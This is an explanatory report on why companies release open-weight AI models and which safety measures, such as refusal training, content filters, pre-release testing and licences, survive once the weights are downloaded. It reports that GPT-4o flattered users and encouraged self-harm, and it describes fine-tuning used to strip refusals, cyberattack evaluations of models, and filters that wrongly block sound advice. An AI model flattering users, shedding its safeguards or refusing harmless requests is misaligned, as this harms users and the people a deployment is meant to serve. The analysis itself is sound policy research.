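# How commercial motives for releasing open-weight AI models shape the safety work that comes with them

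## What an open-weight release contains and which safeguards travel with it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Alibaba, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia publish such models, as do younger companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that gives one away usually has something else to sell, such as chips or cloud computing. It often includes some safety work with the release, such as a filter that screens out harmful requests or a report of test results. Only some of that work still protects people when someone else runs the model on their own or rented servers.

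The releaser is the company that trains a model and publishes its weights. An adopter is anyone who builds on the downloaded model or runs it, such as a bank, a university laboratory, a hobbyist or a criminal.

### What is in the download

A language model predicts the text that should follow by turning its input into numbers and running a long calculation on them. The calculation also uses billions of other numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer's computers adjusted during training until the predictions were good. The weights contain what the model has learned. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk. That is far too many for an office computer, so most adopters need rented machines. IBM's Granite models have 30 billion or fewer, and companies can run them on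 their own premises. Besides the weights, an adopter needs the plan of the calculation (the architecture) and a program that carries it out (the inference code).

Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, is a closed model. Its weights stay on servers that the company controls, and users send requests through an app or an API, a connection that lets one program call another. The company can see the requests, block some of them and close accounts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with all their data and code. At the level just below open weights, customers can train the model further for their own purposes, but the company keeps the weights.

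Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. For AI, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires the code that produced the weights and information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which meets the data requirement. Licences also vary. Meta's Llama models carry restrictive conditions, and Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

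When a release leaves out the training data, outsiders cannot check a developer's claim that it kept dangerous biology out of that data. They can only test the finished model or take the developer's word. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the documents published with models often leave out how much data the developer filtered.

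An open-weight release is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and the change reached everyone because every request ran through its servers. Four months later the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Bengio and colleagues note that a hosting site can deter casual misusers by deleting a model. Anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere.

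Adopters value this permanence. Nobody can withdraw or alter a model they have built a product on, and their data can stay on their own machines. Openness can also help defenders. RedMonk reports that when Hugging Face came under attack and turned to leading closed models for help, their guardrails blocked its requests, and the company defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

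### Five kinds of safety work

Casper and colleagues sort technical safeguards by the stage of a model's life at which a developer applies them. For studying incentives, it is more useful to sort safeguards by what happens to them when someone downloads the model, and to include documents as well as technical measures.

| Kind of safety work | Example | Does it travel with the download? | Can the adopter drop it? |
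|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Training a model to refuse harmful requests; leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Yes, inside the weights | Refusals, yes. Missing knowledge has to be put back, which is harder |
| Separable safeguards | A filter on requests and answers | Only if the releaser publishes it too | Yes, by not running it |
| Testing before release | Measuring whether the model can help with a cyberattack | No, though the results may | There is nothing to drop |
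| Documents and use policies | A description of the model's limits; a list of forbidden uses | Yes, as text | The adopter can ignore them, at some legal risk |
| Monitoring and upkeep after release | Watching for misuse, banning users, repairing faults | No | Yes, by declining the repaired version |

Built-in safeguards are the only protections contained in the weights themselves, and their strength varies widely. Further training can remove a model's refusals. Changing a downloaded model so that its safeguards no longer work is called tampering, and it is common. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) specifically to disable safeguards. Tampering is harder when the developer has filtered the relevant knowledge out of the training data, although how much harder depends on the subject and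 the quality of the filtering.

A separable safeguard runs beside the model, usually as a second, smaller program that reads each request and answer and filters out the bad ones. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable to release with a model and trivial to disable. Both judgements are right because they concern different adopters. A bank with a customer-service chatbot does not want it to abuse customers or give out instructions for fraud, so the bank will keep the filter on and may well be glad to get it free. A fraudster who downloads the same model will leave the filter out. Separable safeguards therefore protect the adopter and its customers, but give almost no protection against an adopter who means harm.

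Testing before release happens on the releaser's own machines and can affect only what the releaser decides to publish. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after launch can still restrict access to a closed model, but not to open weights that others have already downloaded. Ordinary tests also measure the model with its refusals in place, whereas a malicious adopter will use it without them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that releasers need additional tests that account for this. A tampering evaluation is a pre-release test of what a model can do once its safeguards are removed.

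A company can gain time for testing by offering a model through its own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and scheduled the weights for July 27. RedMonk finds that Chinese companies typically wait 10 to 14 days, while American companies have often waited a hundred or more, if they publish the weights at all. These waits are poor evidence of caution, because RedMonk attributes the early delays largely to safety reviews but thinks the recent ones are much more likely to be commercial.

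Documentation and use policies reach the adopter, and an honest one may learn from them what the model is bad at, but they are a weak restraint on misuse. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can enforce a ban on writing malware, for example, by closing the offender's account. After a download, it would have to find out about the breach and then go to court, and RedMonk points out that it is not settled whether copyright covers weights.

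Monitoring and upkeep depend on control of access. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists monitoring, automatic screening and banning users as measures that no developer can apply universally once weights are public. A releaser can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone install it. Some monitoring survives in practice, because a very large model needs a data centre, and the company that runs the data centre can monitor its customers if it chooses to. The same model can therefore have all five kinds of protection on the releaser's website but only weakened refusals on someone else's machine.

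### Complements, externalities and marginal risk

Two products are complements when people buy more of one as the other gets cheaper, as with ink and printers. A free AI model increases demand for the computing power needed to run it, which is one reason a chipmaker such as Nvidia might pay to develop a model and charge nothing for it.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision causing it. If a criminal uses a tampered model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage, though neither had any say in the release. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. Outsiders can also benefit from a release. A researcher can study a free model, or a small broadcaster can adapt one to a minority language, without paying the releaser.

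Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If a hardware shop starts selling bolt cutters, burglars gain almost nothing when three other shops on the street sell the same ones, but they gain more when it is the only shop for miles. Considering marginal risk keeps people from attributing existing dangers to a new model, and releasers can fairly appeal to it.

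Judging each release by the risk it adds has a weakness, which Bengio and colleagues also describe, in that small increases accumulate. If each developer releases a model slightly more capable than the strongest one already available, each can truthfully call the added risk small, yet the models could eventually become capable of serious harm. For example, if each of ten successive releases raised some risk by 5 percent over the level before it, the total increase would be 1.05¹⁰ − 1, or about 63 percent. The added risk also depends on what the release is compared with. A new open-weight model may add little to what closed models can already do and still add a lot to what people can do without a company monitoring them. How much it adds in that second sense depends on how closely open models follow closed ones.

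### Who releases strong models, and how far they trail

As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model overall is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other Chinese developers, chiefly Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are close competitors. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies built seven of the eight. The leading American release is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) published on December 1. Amazon's comparison table also includes open models from Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and the American start-up Thinking Machines. OpenAI, Google and IBM have released smaller open models.

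Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag for December 3 using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. An average over several releases fluctuates less. In an analysis published in May, the research group Epoch AI put this average at four months for the period from January 2026. Both methods count only publicly available closed models, and companies may have had stronger ones in private for some time.

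For cyberattacks, where an unguarded model could do serious damage, the lag looks longer. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Its testers gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to take over and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. Refusals barely hindered the testers. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Because the two estimates rest on different tests, they do not show that open models have fallen further behind since the summer.

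A single figure in months also leaves out a lot of variation. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on the 32-step network. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In Amazon's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one set of programming tasks (77.9 to 75.2) but far lower on Amazon's own set of very long tasks (13.1 to 72.6).

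AISI treats the lag as preparation time, a few months for defenders to use the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. After that, a company can protect against malicious users of its model only through what it built into the weights, or by having decided not to publish them. Both can be expensive, and they mostly protect people who are not the company's customers. Do companies that release weights for commercial reasons spend less on this protection than would be worthwhile if they had to count all the harm it prevents, and if so, what would make them spend more?

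## Why companies give models away, and when they stop

Companies gave away software long before anyone could download a language model. Around 2000, IBM, Sun Microsystems and Hewlett-Packard were paying programmers to work on free programs that their competitors could also use. Economists worked out why this could be profitable. Their explanation accounts for much of what Nvidia and Alibaba do now, and it also predicts when a company will stop giving its work away.

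### The theory of commercial open source

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) argue that a company gains by releasing its own code only if the release raises its profit on a complementary product by enough to make up for what it would have earned by selling the code. They compare the strategy to giving away razors to sell blades. It is therefore most tempting for a company that has little to lose because it is too small to compete or is falling behind the market leader.

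*Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky, states the idea as a rule: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." To commoditize a product is to create so much competition between interchangeable versions that nobody can charge much for it. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting business, and customers who pay less for software have more left to spend on consultants. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell its web server software.

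Spolsky concedes that Netscape's managers probably had no such plan and simply went along with programmers who liked open code. Sun even worked against its own interests by promoting Java, a programming language that let customers replace Sun's computers with anyone else's. The theory explains what a company stands to gain from a release, which is not always why its managers chose it.

When a company pays to develop free software, every competitor selling the same complement also benefits. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected companies to limit such spending unless the beneficiaries organised to share the cost.

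Fosfuri, Giarratana and Luzzi (2008), in *The Penguin Has Entered the Building*, studied which companies release open-source products. They compared the number of releases announced in the trade press between 1995 and 2003 with the patents and trademarks each company already held. Companies with many hardware trademarks released more open-source products, and companies with many software trademarks released fewer. Trademarks are a rough measure of investment in a brand. A well-known computer maker gains when software gets cheaper, but a well-known software maker that gives software away undercuts its own sales. Companies with many software patents also released more open-source products. Fosfuri and colleagues suggest that patents let a company charge for a component that the free program needs, steer the project or deter lawsuits.

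By this reasoning, Nvidia should publish models freely because its brand is in chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic should mostly hold theirs back because their brands are the models. The three companies have roughly followed this pattern.

### An example in dollars

Suppose a cloud company has trained a model. If it keeps the model closed, customers pay it $200 million a year for access and another $400 million for computing to run their applications. If it publishes the weights, nobody pays for access, but many more businesses use the model and spend a total of $2.5 billion a year on computing to run it, 40 percent of which goes to the company. The company makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of computing it sells, and the access fees are all profit because the training costs are the same either way.

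| Millions of dollars a year | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Income from access to the model | 200 | 0 |
| Computing sold to the model's users | 400 | 1,000 |
| Profit on that computing | 160 | 400 |
| Total profit | 360 | 400 |

Publishing the model loses the company $200 million of licence income but adds $240 million to its profit on computing, so it publishes. That $40 million advantage could disappear, though, because other clouds can host the same weights. If they held the company to 30 percent of the market, its profit on computing would be $300 million, a gain of only $140 million, and it would have done better to stay closed. It needs a 36 percent share to break even.

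The quality of the model matters even more. If the model were the best available and selling access to it brought in $500 million, the company would need 66 percent of the computing market to make publishing worthwhile. If better models had cut that income to $20 million, the company would need only 18 percent. The calculation does not include harm to outsiders.

### Five motives

Nvidia is the clearest case of a company selling a complement. *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (International Business Times, 2026) reports chief executive Jensen Huang's view that free AI means more demand for chips. Nvidia spent $6 billion to license technology from the start-up Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers, which *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) describes as part of its push into open models. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so it loses less to free-riding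 competitors than IBM did. In December 2026 it was also urging customers to run models on their own machines, according to *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026). In its own press release, Nvidia gives a different aim, advancing American technology leadership. It may well want both, but a $6 billion deal can be paid for by chip sales and not by technology leadership alone.

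Alibaba's complement is cloud computing. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company publishes many of its Qwen models and charges businesses to run them on its servers. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service that fine-tunes open-weight models for customers, so a good free model gives it more to sell. For such sellers, safety tools can be worth including if they help persuade cautious businesses to adopt the model.

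A company may also publish a model to deny a rival its profits. Meta earns its money from advertising, and in a 2024 letter it said that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model" (cited in Jamison and Yu, *Competing for the Future of AI*, 2026). A good free model limits what OpenAI and Google can charge for theirs without costing Meta any advertising revenue. This motive is inferred, since Meta has not said that it published Llama to hurt anyone. It has given a defensive reason, however. In the same letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained about the limits Apple had placed on Meta's apps and said he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI. *Laws of Tech*, an essay on gwern.net, treats attack and defence as two uses of one strategy. Spolsky similarly read Netscape's free browser as a move to stop Microsoft from controlling the market.

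A company can profit from setting a standard even if it gives the standard away. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Android is free, but it brings Google a lot of business. Nvidia also has a standard to protect in CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) links the Nvidia chief executive's defence of open weights to keeping CUDA relevant. An open model that ran equally well on every chip would also help Nvidia's competitors. Sun made that mistake with Java, which let the same software run on its competitors' computers.

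Some companies that release models hope to learn from their users. On an earnings call in February 2024, Zuckerberg listed improvements by outside developers among Meta's reasons for opening its models. If thousands of people find ways to make Llama faster or cheaper to run, Meta can build their methods into the next version.

Recognition seems to matter most to the younger Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one and that it earned the company respect. An engineer at Moonshot wrote in July 2025 that the company had released Kimi K2's weights mainly to build its reputation, because a closed service would have attracted far less attention. Recognition can also lead to official favour. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model became world news, Liang attended a meeting that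 President Xi Jinping held with leading entrepreneurs. It is unclear whether DeepSeek expected this when it published the model.

### What licence terms reveal

A licence is better evidence of motive than a press release, because each restriction drives away some adopters. Nvidia lets companies download, modify and use its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning without paying or asking permission. Nvidia has little reason to care who hosts the model, as long as they use its chips.

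Meta has been more selective. Since Llama 2, in July 2023, its licence has let nearly everyone use the models free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of a release must ask for permission. Few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta. Zuckerberg said in 2023 that cloud companies reselling Llama should share their income with Meta. He did not expect "a large amount of revenue in the near term" but hoped for some later (Habibi, 2025, *Open Sourcing GPTs*).

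Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial users to display the model's name, which fits a company seeking recognition. RedMonk reported that Moonshot then tightened its terms for K3. Moonshot sells access to its models, so other companies that host Kimi take some of its business. The stricter licence suggests that Moonshot now has more income to protect.

Mistral has a stricter licence for Mistral Large than for its small 7B model, which customers are less likely to pay for. In the licence scores that Jamison and Yu compiled, the 7B model has a standard open-source licence, while Mistral Large's licence rules out commercial use.

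These commercial clauses are also much easier to enforce than a ban on misuse, because a company with 700 million users is easy to find and has a legal department, while most people who write malware are hard to find.

### Does a lead make companies close their models?

Habibi tested this on 86 models by measuring how far each one scored above the best open model of its time on MMLU, a general-knowledge test marked out of 100. Each 10-point increase in that lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would publish the weights. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than other organisations. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other for-profit companies, which puts them about level with the non-profits.

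Habibi argues that a large technology company has many products that improve when outsiders improve its model. A small company has few such products and would rather sell access. A company that owned nearly every use of language models would also gain little from outside help, because its own staff would already be doing most of the work. Openness should therefore appeal most to companies in between. Patents suggest that even the largest companies are in this middle group. IBM's patent applications on language generation covered only a quarter of the technical categories that Habibi found across all such applications, and Microsoft's covered 12 percent.

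The regression shows a correlation in a small sample of early models and excludes models without a reported or estimated test score. Still, the result is what Lerner and Tirole's conditions and the dollar example predict, because a company with a larger lead gives up more licence income by releasing its model.

### Closing a model to keep customers

A company may also restrict a model that has no lead. Xu and colleagues analyse a developer that sells a model to one business customer over two periods. In the first period, the developer is the only supplier and chooses a fee and a level of openness, which covers documentation and tools as well as weights. In the second period, a competitor offers a model of similar capability at a low fee.

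The customer has to put work into adapting whichever model it uses. Openness reduces that work, but it also makes a later switch easier, because the customer can reuse published tools and settings with the competitor's model. Experience pulls the other way, since the customer learns things about the first model that do not carry over to another. Call the customer's use in the first period Q, the value of the experience gained per unit of use k, and the developer's openness η. The customer stays if

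kQ ≥ η

that is, if its experience saves at least as much work as the published material would save it with the competitor. Lowering the fee increases use, and so experience, without helping the competitor.

The developer then chooses the most profitable combination of fee and openness. Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with a case in which openness can be at most 1.5. With the values they chose, their formulas give these results for three strengths of learning:

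| Value of experience (k) | Strategy | Fee | Openness | Customer in period two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | High | 1.50 | Leaves |
| 0.20 | Defend | High | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.25 | Dominate | Low | 1.29 | Stays |

When experience counts for little, keeping the customer isn't worthwhile for the developer, so it opens the model fully to encourage use and charges a high fee while it can. When experience counts for more, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and the developer cuts openness sharply to do it. When experience counts for more still, a low fee builds up so much of it that the developer can be open again and still keep the customer.

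Openness therefore falls and then rises, even though the model has not become better or more dangerous. Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire, because a developer that can no longer keep the customer has no reason to charge a low fee. Their analysis fits companies that charge for running their own models, such as Alibaba, better than it fits Nvidia. It also leaves out differences in capability, so it complements Habibi's result but does not test it.

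### Do the benefits come later?

Jamison and Yu tried to estimate how much of the reward for openness is immediate. They collected monthly data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, from July 2023 to October 2025. They measured adoption by counting the derivative models that people published on Hugging Face, and scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 based on its weights, licence, data and other features.

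Their reasoning is that a company opens a model until a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in. They write this as

Y = φX₁ + νX₂

Y is the cost of a little more openness, including the help it gives to imitators. X₁ is the extra adoption this openness brings now, and X₂ is that adoption weighted by how much it should improve the company's next model. φ and ν measure what each kind of benefit is worth to the company. Jamison and Yu conclude that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the cost, and that companies must therefore be counting on later ones. Qwen was the only developer for which they found a statistically clear immediate benefit.

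Jamison and Yu also found that openness increases adoption less for better models. The estimated effect is 6.453 − 14.923q, where q is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is clearly positive for the median model, which has a quality of 0.169, but falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43, and the best models in the data were above that. Jamison and Yu suggest that the strongest models are too large for most adopters to run themselves, so free weights attract them less.

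The "less than half" figure is hard to rely on because nobody outside the companies knows what openness costs them. Jamison and Yu assumed a value of 2.5 for φ and calculated the cost that would make the companies' choices sensible. They then used that cost to estimate φ, and got 0.03. The two values should match, but the calculation became unstable when Jamison and Yu repeated it to try to bring them together. Starting with a φ of 1 or 5 instead changed the estimates enormously, although the later benefits still came out larger than the immediate ones.

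The evidence that companies learn from their adopters is even weaker. An additional 100 adopters is associated with a score 0.05 higher for the next model, which is a large improvement given a median of 0.169. But this estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. It also doesn't control for date. Hugging Face grew over these years while models improved across the industry, so adopter counts and scores would have risen together even if no company had learned from its adopters.

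It is also unclear how a releaser would learn from adopters, since it can't see what they do on their own machines. Jamison and Yu point to what adopters make public, such as fine-tuning methods, data and reports of faults, including safety faults. Adopters publish a lot of this material. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models by August 2026.

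Habibi offers some evidence on who produces such material. After Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, language-model researchers became 40 to 140 percent more active on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with programmers outside AI, though their activity had already begun to rise. The increase in public code was clear only among academics. So a company that releases a model can learn from university researchers and hobbyists, but it sees much less of what businesses do with the model. Xu and colleagues assume that the adopter does the learning, which seems closer to the truth when, say, a bank runs the model on its own servers.

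It is plausible that companies don't release open models for immediate income, and this fits what Meta and DeepSeek have said about their reasons. It is much more doubtful that they do so to learn from users. A better reputation or easier hiring would also benefit them later, and the study does not measure either separately. A company that mainly wanted usage data would do better to keep its model closed.

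### Why Meta and Alibaba held models back

Lerner and Tirole observed that a company may find it hard to convince outsiders that it will keep its code open. Netscape's first proposed licence allowed it to turn the community's work back into a private product, and programmers were suspicious. A company that has published one model's weights has no obligation to publish the next model's.

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 through its own apps and an API, without publishing the weights. In July 2025, Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He repeated the safety point on an earnings call the same day. He also raised a commercial concern, that some models were becoming too large for most people to run and that publishing them might mainly help Meta's competitors.

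Meta's position had also changed. In 2023 it was behind OpenAI and had no income from models to lose, which is when Lerner and Tirole expect a company to release its technology openly. Once Meta offers its own model through an API, publishing the weights would let any cloud company sell the same service. Meta has still released open models since Muse Spark, but it now decides model by model.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which Bloomberg reported on in November 2026, is closed as well. Alibaba claims it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The company had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while publishing smaller models, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. The reason is probably competition from other clouds, though this is an inference. Anyone can host an open Qwen model, but customers who want the closed flagship have to go through Alibaba. The smaller models still bring in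 developers, some of whom will later pay for the larger one.

OpenAI came to a similar arrangement after years of keeping its new language models closed. On August 5, 2025, it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. Anyone who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it, so the free models took little business away.

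### Caution or profit?

OpenAI also had a safety reason for keeping GPT-5 closed. It had delayed gpt-oss that summer for further safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the release could not be undone. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and it also earns more when sold through an API. A cautious company and a purely profit-seeking one would therefore both publish the weaker model and keep the stronger one closed. If both are equally likely to do this, an observer can't use the decision to work out which kind of company made it.

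Habibi's result has the same ambiguity. A model's lead over the best open model measures how much income its developer would give up by publishing it, but it is also a fair measure of marginal risk. A company that cared only about marginal risk would therefore produce the same pattern as one that cared only about money. Once Habibi accounted for the lead, a model's absolute quality made no difference to whether its developer published it. This counts slightly against a stricter kind of caution, since a developer worried about dangerous abilities as such should have become more reluctant as models improved. But most of the models in the sample were too weak to be very dangerous, so even a cautious developer had little reason to withhold them.

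Better evidence would come from cases in which caution and profit favor different decisions. A company that withheld a model with worrying biological abilities and hardly any commercial value would be showing caution, because it would have little income to protect. A company would also be showing caution if it delayed a commercially attractive release until it had tested what the model could do without its refusals. If a company cites safety when it withholds a model's weights, then publishes them as soon as a competitor catches up, without further tests or safeguards, profit is the more likely reason for withholding them. Even then, the company could argue that the competitor's release had reduced the marginal risk of releasing its own model.

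A closed model is equally safe from tampering whether the company withheld it for profit or out of caution. Once competitors catch up, a company that was protecting its income has good reason to publish the weights, but it had no commercial reason to make them safer to release while the model was closed.

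## Safety tools that help a model get adopted

A company that wants to build a customer-service chatbot on a free model has to worry that the chatbot might insult a customer, invent a refund policy or explain how to launder money, because the company would get the complaints. A free filter reduces this worry, so it is a complement of the model, much as the model is a complement of chips or cloud computing.

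Filters are also cheap to give away, because some companies had already built them for their own use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents the tool as an open version of Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses to check its own products. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, according to its developers, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues. Even a new filter costs little by AI standards. Nvidia made its latest one by fine-tuning a small model Google had published. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists only 10,500 training examples for Google's ShieldGemma, though Alibaba used 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard.

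### The main families

Meta began publishing such tools in December 2023 under the name Purple Llama. The project's stated aim, which Willison quotes in *Announcing Purple Llama*, was to "level the playing field" for developers who want to deploy AI responsibly. Llama Guard, its best-known tool, labels messages as safe or unsafe. Prompt Guard looks for messages meant to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. LlamaFirewall runs several detectors together and also checks model-written code for security flaws. Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025, along with new versions of Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy*.

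| Company | Latest filter | Released | Parameters | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 12 billion | Text and images, against 14 hazard categories |
| Meta | Prompt Guard 2 | April 2025 | 22 or 86 million | Attempts to trick the model |
| Google | ShieldGemma 2 | March 2025 | 4 billion | Images (the first ShieldGemma checks text) |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | 20 or 120 billion | Text, against a policy the adopter writes |
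| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Text, with a middle label for controversial cases |
| IBM | Granite Guardian 4.1 | April 2026 | 8 billion | Harmful text, invented facts, or the adopter's own criteria |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | 4 billion | Text and images, against fixed categories or the adopter's policy |

Researchers still use the 2025 tools as baselines. The November paper *PGuard* (2026) compares a new filter with Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard.

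IBM and Nvidia have the newest filters, and both sell mainly to businesses. IBM's Granite Guardian works with any language model, open or closed, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*. Nvidia also publishes NeMo Guardrails, a software library that connects filters to a chatbot and controls which checks run before and after each answer. It had reached version 0.22 by June 2026, and Nvidia's *Release Notes* list connections to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

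### Checking a message against a fixed list

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's chatbot: "I have $5,000 in savings earning 1 percent, and I owe $3,000 on my credit card at 24 percent. Should I pay off the card?" The right answer is yes, because the debt costs $720 a year in interest, while the same $3,000 earns $30 in savings.

If the bank uses Llama Guard, its software first inserts the question into a template that also contains instructions and a list of 14 hazard categories, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of tools that run code). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the wording. Llama Guard answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the categories that apply. This question is harmless, so it should pass, and the chatbot drafts its reply. The software then puts the question and the reply into a second template, and Llama Guard judges only the reply.

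Category S6 covers specialized financial, medical or legal advice. The reply advises a customer on what to do with their savings, so Llama Guard could well output "unsafe" and "S6". The bank's software would then replace the reply with an apology, even though the advice was good.

Meta calls Llama Guard customizable, and the bank can delete S6 from the form or rewrite its description. But Llama Guard learned its categories from labelled examples, so it may apply a very different rule badly. *TRACE* lists it as not supporting custom categories.

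The bank could also run only one of the two checks. Checking the question catches a problem before the chatbot writes anything, while checking only the reply lets the chatbot try to answer a bad question well. In Meta's own tests, reported in a model description that Nvidia hosts, checking questions prevented more violations than checking replies did, but also caused more refusals.

### Checking it against the bank's own policy

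OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no list of prohibited content, so its users must write their own policy. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a competing filter, had to supply a policy to test gpt-oss-safeguard. A bank's policy might allow its chatbot to explain interest and compare the cost of a debt with the return on savings, but forbid it to recommend particular investments.

The software sends this policy to gpt-oss-safeguard together with the question and the draft reply. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It might note that the reply compares a debt with savings, which the policy allows, and mentions no investment, and then approve the reply. If the bank later decides that even this comparison is too risky, an employee can change a sentence in the policy without retraining the model.

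OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving it policies and content and rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. This gave it practice in applying rules as well as in recognizing one kind of bad content. The model's written reasoning helps staff review disputed decisions, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy.

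Nvidia's filter can apply its default categories or a custom policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives the example of someone asking which supplements might lower their cholesterol. The question is unsafe under the default categories but safe under a policy that permits general health advice. Having the filter write out its reasoning before its verdict did not always improve the verdict. In Nvidia's tests with custom policies, it raised the score for a game developer from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film producer from 0.86 to 0.73.

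### How well the filters work

In Meta's tests on English replies, its Llama Guard 4 filter caught 69 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught only 43 percent of the unsafe replies. If a chatbot wrote 10,000 replies in English and 100 were unsafe, a filter with the English rates would catch 69 of those and block 1,089 safe ones. A bank using the filter would probably see fewer false alarms, because most of its chatbot's replies would be plainly harmless, while safety tests contain many borderline cases. Nvidia ran its own filter on three sets of ordinary questions about images and documents, and the filter wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 6 percent of each set.

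Two comparisons by developers of competing filters give very different rankings. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe messages a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also scores filters out of 100, and these are the results of both for English:

| Filter | *OpenGuardrails* | *YuFeng-XGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 76.2 | 66.9 |
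| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 72.4 | 62.7 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 72.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), strict | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), loose | 84.3 | 89.4 |

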